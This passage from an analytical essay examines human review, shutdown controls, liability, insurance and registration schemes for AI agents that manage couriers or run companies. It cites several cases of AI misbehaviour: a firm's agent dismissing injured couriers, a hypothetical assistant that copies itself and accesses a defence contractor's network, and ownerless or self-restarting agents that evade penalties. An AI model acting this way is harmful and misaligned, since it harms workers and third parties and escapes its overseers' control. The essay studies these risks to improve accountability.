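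Random checks are still useful for measuring errors. In 20 working days, one reviewer would check 1,920 randomly chosen decisions and find roughly 23 errors. The firm would correct hardly any of its mistakes this way, but it would learn roughly how common they are and whether they include kinds that nobody complains about.

### Taking the blame for the machine

A reviewer who cannot catch a system's mistakes can still be blamed for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

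The best-known example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver was supposed to be monitoring it. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention, as people can be expected to do when they watch a machine that usually works.

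Green gives an example in which senior officials were more to blame. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but he had not chosen to give investigators such an unreliable tool.

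Schmitz and Bryson worry that people will blame software for what an organisation did. A moral crumple zone shifts the blame to a person instead, which also protects the organisation. Suppose the night supervisor at Marek's firm confirms 300 dismissals in a batch. The firm can then say that a person made the decision and that, if it was wrong, she was careless. If nobody had reviewed the dismissals, Marek's complaint would have to be about whoever gave the software the power to dismiss people. The firm may also be willing to use worse software because it believes someone is checking. A nominal reviewer can therefore leave Marek worse off than having no reviewer.

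A court can tell whether human review was more than a formality if it asks what the reviewer actually did, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber's fraud team. The useful evidence is how long she had for each case, what was on her screen, how often she reversed a decision and what happened to her when she did. If the records show a quota of 300 cases a night, the person who set it should have to explain it. The reviewer is rightly to blame if she had an hour and the full file but never opened it.

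### What review offers besides accuracy

Defenders of human review can reply that, besides catching mistakes, it might make the manager who sets the software's targets more careful beforehand, even if it has no such effect on the software itself. If she knows that a colleague will read a sample of the dismissals and report any pattern to the board, she has a reason to ask how the agent treats injured couriers. Even a small sample could have this effect, provided that the reports sometimes have consequences. None of the experiments tested for this effect.

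Reviewers can also supply context. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study likewise thought their strength was assessing an applicant's particular situation. Their opinion is weak evidence on its own, because people tend to overrate their own judgement. But experiments that give the reviewer and the AI the same facts cannot measure what a reviewer learns from a conversation.

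Finally, review can give the affected person a hearing. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the AI Act, counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside equal treatment. Job seekers seem to want something similar. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) asked people to choose between hypothetical hiring processes. They were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose one in which AI made suggestions and a human decided than one in which AI decided alone. A right to appeal, an opt-out and a bias audit also made a process more attractive, though less so. The value people placed on those three features hardly changed as the AI's error rate rose, so they apparently wanted them for more than correcting errors. The study could not show that the value they placed on human involvement was equally stable.

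This is a good argument for letting Marek speak to someone who can change the decision. He may accept a dismissal more easily if a person has listened to him, even if she rarely changes her mind. The argument gives little support to having the supervisor approve 300 dismissals in a batch, because she hears nobody, and it might even be a reason to object to the practice. The job seekers presumably preferred a human decision because they expected the human to think about it, and an employer that advertises human review while its reviewers copy the software is taking advantage of that expectation.

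### Controlling goals, limits and shutdown

People can also control an AI manager without reviewing its individual decisions. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), describes using human judgement during design and live monitoring as well as after a decision. For an AI manager, this means choosing its goal, limiting what it may do, monitoring its overall results and being able to shut it down.

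Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, propose that every agent in a small company have a one-page charter that names a human owner and lists the agent's purpose, data, permitted and forbidden actions, and shutdown procedure. In one of their designs, the agent handles narrowly defined standard cases alone and passes every deviation to a person. They advise companies not to start with decisions about employment or salaries. The framework is reasonable but still needs testing, since the paper reports no new data.

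Limits on what the agent may do scale much better than human review. Marek's firm could write a rule that bars the agent from using health information and requires a person to decide whenever a courier has reported an injury in the past month. The rule might take an afternoon to write, and it would apply to all 4,000 decisions every day. It would also have protected Marek more reliably than a supervisor who saw only his on-time rate. Monitoring overall results can reveal discrimination that can't be seen in any single file, such as a high dismissal rate among injured couriers.

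But a firm can only forbid what somebody has thought of, and nobody at this firm expected the agent to connect injuries with lateness. A reviewer who hears from three injured couriers in a month might notice the connection and ask for a new limit. Reviewing cases is therefore more valuable if the reviewer can get the system changed as well as the decision.

A shutdown procedure works only if someone realises in time that the agent has gone wrong. OpenAI did not learn of its agents' probable part in the Hugging Face attack until a week after the attack ended. The courier firm must also be able to manage without the agent. If it has dismissed its dispatchers and nobody has drawn up a rota by hand for two years, shutting the agent down would leave thousands of couriers without work the next morning, and managers might keep a harmful system running to avoid that. The firm would need to keep some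 people who can do the dispatchers' job, and let them practise by occasionally running a depot without the agent.

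## Making penalties and compensation work without a human manager

Careful reviewers, limits on an agent's power and staff who can still draw up a rota by hand all cost money. A firm has a financial reason to pay for them only if it expects to pay when its AI manager causes harm. A human manager who causes harm can lose her job, her reputation or, in serious cases, her freedom. Without a human manager, the law has to influence the firm through its money and through the people who own, finance or insure it.

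### What sanctions are for

Sanctions can compensate victims, deter harm and express blame. Compensation depends least on having a human manager. If a court awards Marek €20,000 for lost income, the money is worth the same to him whether it comes from a manager, a company or an insurer. Managers seldom pay such awards even now, because their employer is usually liable and has more money.

Deterrence requires someone who expects the sanction, wants to avoid it and can reduce the risk. An owner who fears losing her investment may have the agent tested more thoroughly. An agent whose goal is profit may also respond in a limited way, by treating an expected fine as a cost, like a rise in the price of fuel. It doesn't have to suffer for this to work. But an operator can switch off a program's response to penalties, as Schmitz and Bryson point out, so she needs a reason of her own to leave it on.

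Expressing blame is the hardest of these to do without a person. A court can publicly condemn a company, but people who blame someone normally expect an answer, such as remorse, an apology or a defence. Software can produce an apology, though Marek would have little reason to value it. This leaves the retribution gap that Danaher described. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument that punishing a machine could satisfy a victim's psychological need for justice. Some couriers might feel better if they saw the agent deleted, but an employer could also use the deletion to distract people from its own part in the harm.

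Leibo and colleagues add that sanctions can take a faulty system out of use and correct it. Neither requires the target of the sanction to be capable of suffering. For example, a court could order Marek's firm to stop using its agent until an independent tester approves a new version.

### Harms that are larger than the company

A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), where "judgment proof" means having too little money to pay what a court orders.

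Suppose an AI agent runs a small company that charges batteries for couriers' electric bicycles. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance of a fire that would do $10 million of damage to the flats next door. The company has assets of $1 million, and limited liability protects its owners from paying more. If p is the chance of the harm, H its size and A the company's assets, the company's expected liability is:

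p × min(H, A)

The formula uses min(H, A), the smaller of H and A, because the company cannot lose more than it has. Its expected liability is 2 per cent of $1 million, or $20,000 a year, while the expected harm to everyone is 2 per cent of $10 million, or $200,000 a year. If fireproof storage would remove the risk for $50,000 a year, it would prevent more harm than it costs. But it would save the company only $20,000 a year, so the company does not buy it.

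The company would buy the storage if it had at least $2.5 million to lose, because 2 per cent of that is $50,000. Shavell also noticed that such companies carry out too much dangerous activity. If no precaution were available and charging batteries earned $100,000 a year, the business would do more harm than good on average, but its owners would still want to keep running it.

A human director could make the same calculation, but she also has something to lose that does not depend on the company's assets. Suppose a fatal fire would end her career, a loss she values at $2 million. That adds $40,000 a year to the $20,000 that the company counts, so she would approve the storage. Replacing her with an agent that considers only the company's balance sheet would remove that reason to buy it.

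Owners can make the problem worse by dividing a business into small companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had injured a pedestrian. Its owner allegedly ran his taxis through ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court held that this was not enough to make him personally liable. Owners can also have a company lease its equipment or pledge it to a lender, which leaves even less for victims. Lynn LoPucki argued in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that ordinary businesses could avoid paying judgments in these ways, long before he wrote about companies run by algorithms.

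For everyday decisions about workers, the bigger problem is probably that many workers never claim. Most large employers could easily pay for one wrongful dismissal. But if a firm wrongly dismisses 1,000 couriers, each of whom loses $5,000, and only one in ten claims, it pays $500,000 for $5 million of harm. Collective claims and larger penalties could correct this, but more insurance would not, because insurers also pay only when somebody claims.

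### When compulsory insurance helps

The battery company would not buy full insurance voluntarily, because a fair premium would be $200,000 a year and the company can lose only $1 million. If the law makes it buy $10 million of cover, it has to pay for the whole risk. An insurer that inspects the building would charge almost nothing for fire risk once the fireproof storage was in place, so spending $50,000 on the storage would save the company nearly $200,000 in premiums.

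This works only if the cover is large enough and the premium depends on the precaution:

| Insurance | What the company saves by removing the risk | Does it buy the storage for $50,000? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | No |
| $10 million of cover, cheaper for safe companies | $200,000 | Yes |
| $10 million of cover, at the same price for everyone | Nothing | No |
| $1 million of cover, cheaper for safe companies | $40,000 | No |

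Insurance at a single price for everyone ensures the neighbours receive compensation, but it gives the company even less reason to be careful than no insurance would. Shavell also pointed out this danger. It is serious with AI managers because an insurer can see fireproof storage but may find it much harder to tell whether somebody has tested an agent properly.

Insurance is also harder to provide when companies share an AI model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies like this one and collects $200 million in premiums. If the fires are independent, it can expect about 20 a year and pay for them from the premiums. If all the companies use the same model, and there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a flaw in it starts a fire at every company, most years will have no fires and an occasional year will have 1,000. The average cost is the same, but in the bad year the insurer owes $10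 billion. The insurer itself may then be judgment proof, unless it has very large reserves or other insurers share the risk.

Many employers already have to insure against injuries to their workers. In Britain, they need at least £5 million of cover (about $6 million), while most American states require insurance that pays injured employees whoever was at fault. Larger American employers usually pay more if they have a bad safety record, which gives them a reason to prevent accidents. Both systems would generally exclude a self-employed courier like Marek, so requiring this insurance for the people an AI manages may help more than inventing a new kind of policy.

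### What insurers exclude and cover

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from firms' existing policies. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026. An insurer can add them to a firm's general liability policy to exclude claims for injury, property damage or defamation arising from generative AI, which includes language models. If the battery company's policy had such an exclusion and its agent had planned the charging, the insurer might refuse to pay for the fire. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI.

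Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The German company Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 a start-up called Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London market that cover claims against a firm whose AI performs worse than expected. These insurers normally assess a system before they cover it, so they can reward careful firms. But a policy that measures an agent against its past performance may not help the victims of an agent that always performed badly.

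These exclusions would matter less for Marek's dismissal than for the fire, because general liability policies usually exclude disputes between employers and workers anyway. Firms buy separate cover for discrimination and wrongful dismissal, though those policies could also come to exclude AI. Insurers often refuse to cover deliberate wrongs, and many legal systems bar them from paying fines, because a fine deters very little if someone else pays it.

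Excluding AI from a liability insurance policy can improve safety if it makes a firm with plenty of assets pay for its own mistakes, because the firm then has more reason to be careful. The exclusion does the most damage when the firm has few assets, because then neither the firm nor its insurer pays. Lawmakers who require insurance therefore have to specify what it must cover and prepare for the possibility that no insurer will offer it at a price small firms can afford.

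### Self-driving corporations

In *Self-Driving Corporations?*, Armour and Eidenmüller (2020) consider what should replace the liability of human managers when software runs a whole company. They expect the first such companies to be subsidiaries with very limited tasks. A taxi group, for example, could put each self-driving car in its own company and let software handle that company's orders and bills. The arrangement would be the same as in *Walkovszky*, except that there would be no driver to sue.

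Some places may already allow companies to operate without human directors. Company law in the Cayman Islands does not require any director to be human. Delaware does, but Armour and Eidenmüller note that, on one reading of its law, a company can use its charter to dispense with the board.

Armour and Eidenmüller would require a company's founders to declare, before it does any business, that its controlling algorithm pursues goals within a range set by law. The authorities would dissolve the company if it later left that range. Armour and Eidenmüller do not want officials to decide which companies are socially acceptable, because this would create uncertainty and discourage useful investments.

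The battery company would probably pass this assessment. Making a profit from charging batteries is an acceptable goal, and the agent could pursue it faithfully without ever buying fireproof storage. A rule requiring that storage would work better, but officials would first have to know about the danger. Prior assessment helps most with risks that experts already understand, and much less with an agent's unexpected discovery that injured couriers are often late.

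Armour and Eidenmüller would also make the company strictly liable for unlawful harm its algorithm caused, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. They choose the company over the software's developer because the company decides how to use the software and benefits from it, and can therefore usually prevent harm most cheaply. This seems right for storing batteries. It is less convincing when the harm comes from a flaw in a model that the company rents and cannot inspect, because the developer could correct the flaw for thousands of customers at once.

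In the example, strict liability alone changes nothing, because the $20,000 figure is already based on the company always having to pay, and the company still has only $1 million. Armour and Eidenmüller recognise this and would also require insurance, with a minimum that could depend on the type of business. A company without human directors would have to prove that it had cover before the authorities would register it. Armour and Eidenmüller reject a very high capital requirement because it would keep out new firms and because a company in trouble may already have lost its capital when victims need it.

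Their alternative is to make shareholders pay what the company cannot. If the fire cost $10 million and the company paid $1 million, the shareholders would owe the remaining $9 million in proportion to their shares. Someone with 10 per cent of the shares would owe $900,000, and someone with 0.001 per cent would owe $90. Together, the company and its owners would face the full expected cost of $200,000 a year, so they would want the storage.

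One objection is that limited liability helps businesses raise money, because people can invest without risking their homes. Armour and Eidenmüller take this seriously, especially for new technology. But on an older view, companies exist by permission of the state. *The Corporate Legal Person* (Susan Watson, 2019) discusses how this view developed. On that view, it is fairly natural for the state to attach a condition to limited liability, such as requiring the owners to keep a human in charge or accept more of the risk. Unlike the neighbours, who did not choose to live beside the batteries, people who dislike the condition can invest in something else.

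The practical problem is finding shareholders who can pay. If the only shareholder is another company with $10,000, unlimited liability adds almost nothing. Owners can also hide behind chains of companies in several countries. Armour and Eidenmüller accept that compulsory insurance avoids this problem, so there is good reason to prefer it where insurers can judge the risk. Shareholder liability may be more useful where insurers can't judge the risk, provided the owners are known and have money.

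### Registering agents through companies

Even the company responsible for an agent may be hard to find. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell the man that his network has been using a defence contractor's. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection.

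Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that a court may want to establish. "Thin identity" connects an agent's act to a human who can answer for it. "Thick identity" separates agents by their goals, so that a penalty affects the agent that misbehaved and not an unrelated copy.

They propose to establish both through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI agents run and people own. A public register would list the owners. Every official act would need a digital signature that anyone could check against the register. The agent in charge could give other agents narrower powers, such as spending up to $100 or reading a file without changing it. Anything an agent did with a valid signature would count as the company's act, even if the agent misused its powers.

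This would help Marek more than most proposals. The notice that ended his contract would carry a signature he could trace to a company and its owners. The company could not defend itself by saying that a subordinate agent had exceeded its authority. But the register would show only who was behind the dismissal, not whether his injury report had caused it.

Arbel and colleagues think firms will adopt A-corps partly because customers will want to know whom they can sue. They accept that customer demand will not protect strangers, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated car, because strangers never choose to deal with the company. They would therefore eventually make registration compulsory for agents that act in public and require businesses to check the signatures of agents they deal with.

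A-corp owners would normally have limited liability, so registration does not solve the battery company's problem. The company would still have $1 million and count only $20,000. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can make owners pay if they gave a company too little capital or used it for fraud, and they are open to greater owner liability if experience shows it is needed. *Walkovszky* suggests that courts may be reluctant to make owners pay merely because a company is small. A-corps would work much better if registration also required insurance.

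### Penalising the AI itself

The more ambitious part of the proposal is to influence the AI by taking the company's assets. Arbel and colleagues compare a harmful agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder. Walmart may have been unable to foresee or prevent the crime, so the law also needs to give the employee a reason not to commit it. Similarly, an agent's owner may not know what it is planning. But the agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so it has a reason to avoid acts that would make it lose them, whether or not it feels anything.

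In the example, this might be enough if the agent's plans depended on the company surviving and it valued this future at $2 million beyond the present assets. It would then have $3 million to lose and would buy the storage, as the human director did. But if it could start again in a new company with a copy of itself, it would lose much less in a bankruptcy. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which people set up to continue a business while leaving its debts behind. They argue that penalties work on humans partly because we cannot easily change our bodies and relationships, and that institutions would have to create similar obstacles for AI.

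One proposal draws on Roman law. A slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, called a *peculium*, to do business with, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. The modern version would require an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance before it could act. A fund of $1 million would not improve the battery company's position, so the size of the fund matters more than whether the owner or the agent holds it.

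There is little evidence that current agents would respond to penalties as Arbel and colleagues hope. They expect companies to go bankrupt unless their agents protect the assets, as badly run firms do today. Weeding out bad agents this way could take many failures, each with victims. Luna's main fault as a manager was that it forgot its own rules, and a larger fine would not have fixed that. Penalties can make an agent avoid harms it has considered, but somebody else has to make it consider the right ones. For now, it is safer to penalise the owners, who can buy better software or give the agent less power.

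### Companies that move out of reach

The algorithm-run companies that LoPucki warned about might escape all of these penalties. An algorithm could use its company's legal identity to hide that it was not human. The company could also move its registration abroad, so LoPucki thought it almost impossible for any government to enforce a ban alone.

Armour and Eidenmüller largely agree about the competition between countries. They expect many governments to offer lax rules to attract investment, and call it naive to rely on states to cooperate voluntarily. Some legal systems apply the law of the country where a company is actually managed, wherever it is registered. That gives little protection when software manages the company, because the owners can easily have the software manage it from the country of registration.

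Arbel and colleagues answer that governments can control access to their markets, computing power and other things a company needs. A foreign company could register wherever it liked, but it would need recognised credentials to rent servers or sell to American customers. Countries already treat cars similarly. A driver who crosses a border does not have to register his car again, but he usually needs insurance that is valid in the country he enters.

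This reply works well for most employers. Marek's firm needs depots, bicycles and couriers in the city, so the local authorities can seize its property or block its app no matter where the firm is registered. The reply works less well for online businesses, especially criminal ones, whose customers may prefer not to know who is behind them. Arbel and colleagues would make businesses that fail to check an agent's credentials share its liability. That should persuade banks and large hosting companies to check, because they have a lot to lose, but it probably won't persuade a seller of stolen passwords.

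A company can also satisfy the A-corp rules by paying somebody with no money to be its registered owner. The authorities could find that person but could not collect much from them. Registration therefore has to identify the people who actually control and profit from the company, which is difficult even for ordinary companies.

### The case against Ooki DAO

American regulators have already taken legal action against an organisation that had no manager. Ooki DAO was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a kind of organisation that runs partly on computer code and whose decisions are put to a vote of the people who hold its digital tokens. Its software let people make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency. A company called bZeroX operated the software from 2019 to 2021 and then handed control to the token holders, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against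 Ooki DAO*. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading in the United States, said the founders hoped this would put the business beyond the reach of the law.

In September 2022 the CFTC sued Ooki DAO for operating an illegal trading platform. Ooki DAO had no office or director to receive the papers, so the CFTC submitted them through the help chat box on its website and posted a notice in its online forum. Several cryptocurrency groups objected that this was not proper notice. The judge told the CFTC to serve the two founders as well, since they were identifiable token holders. He held that the organisation had received proper notice because the CFTC had plausibly described it as an unincorporated association under Californian law, according to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*. An unincorporated association is a group of people with a common purpose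 who have not formed a company, and a claimant can sue the group without naming every member.

The CFTC won its case against Ooki DAO by default because nobody appeared to defend it. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the investment firm Grayscale, who called the case only a limited precedent for that reason. He also said that anyone who appeared might have identified themselves as a member and become personally liable. A human manager can be ordered to appear and explain what happened, but in this case the fear of liability gave everyone who could have explained a reason to stay away.

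On 8 June 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that a DAO could be liable as an association, according to Katten's *No Exemption for DAO from Commodity Exchange Act and CFTC Regulations*. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023) sets the penalty at $643,542. Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023) reports that this was three times the statutory amount of $214,514 per violation. The court also permanently banned Ooki DAO from trading and from registering with the CFTC.

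The order to shut down the website may have been more effective than the fine. The court directed it to Ooki DAO and to any company that hosted the site or registered its address (CFTC, 2023). Those companies had offices and staff, so they could receive an order and had reason to obey it. Baker McKenzie suggests that closing the site may have been the only way to give the ban any effect. But the underlying software ran on the Ethereum blockchain, so somebody could in principle build another website for it.

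The judgment did not make any token holder personally liable. The founders, whom the CFTC could find, had separately agreed to pay $250,000 when it filed its case. It is not publicly clear whether the CFTC ever collected anything from Ooki DAO itself. Such a penalty would go to the government, not to customers.

After thieves took about $55 million from the platform in 2021, some of the customers who lost money sued the DAO, its founders and several investors for negligence. In March 2023 another federal judge held that the customers had plausibly alleged that the DAO was a partnership and that token holders with voting rights were partners. Each partner is normally liable for all of a partnership's debts, which would be much harsher than the proportional liability that Armour and Eidenmüller consider. It could also discourage the people best placed to supervise the software from taking part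 in decisions. One CFTC commissioner objected to the founders' settlement partly because it based membership on voting, so a token holder could avoid liability by not voting.

The Ooki DAO case is only a partial guide to companies run by AI, because humans voted on the DAO's decisions and the regulator knew who had founded it. But the case shows that a court can act against an organisation without finding a manager, and that this works best when the court also identifies the founders and the businesses the organisation depends on. If an AI company's founders had disappeared, the court could identify only those businesses.

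### Agents without owners

An agent with no owner would be even harder to penalise. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes software that writes and sells a newsletter, collects the payments and pays for its own servers. If the record of its ownership disappeared, the newsletter would continue. The owner might also hide the connection to avoid taxes or regulation. An agent that paid no tax could charge less than its competitors, so customers might switch to it.

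Fagan calls this an emerging economic reality, but his newsletter and a similar tax-filing service are hypothetical. Most agents today depend on an account that some person or company opened. Truly ownerless agents are therefore a problem to prepare for, though it is already easy to imagine agents whose owners hide.

Fagan would use ordinary property law to find such agents an owner. If an agent runs on a server that only one person uses, it should normally belong to that person. If it runs on a large provider's servers and nobody can trace its owner, it should belong to whoever first gains access to its code and takes control of it. If an agent is worth too little for anyone to bother capturing it, a government or charity could pay a bounty to the person who does.

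A rule that rewards the first person to take control could encourage people to break into agents that still have owners. A court or public register should therefore confirm that an agent is ownerless before anyone can claim it. The rule also has to settle who pays for harm the agent has already done. If the battery company's agent had no owner and had caused the fire, nobody would take on a $10 million debt to claim it. If the new owner did not inherit the debt, the neighbours would receive only whatever money the agent held.

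Even that money may be difficult to seize. A bank can freeze an account on a court's order, but cryptocurrency usually moves only when someone uses the right digital key. If only the agent has the key, the court may have to wait until the money reaches an exchange or another business that obeys its orders. The court can more easily order a hosting company to stop running the agent. This prevents further harm but may also destroy the key, and with it any chance of compensation, so investigators should copy the agent's data before anyone switches it off.

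Victims of ownerless agents would probably need a common fund. Britain has one for people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers. Motor insurers finance it and recover the cost through everyone's premiums. A fund for AI could collect a small charge from companies that sell computing power or from firms that deploy agents. It would do little to deter someone from releasing an agent and disappearing. But it could give hosting companies a reason to check who their customers are, if those that hosted more untraceable agents had to pay more.
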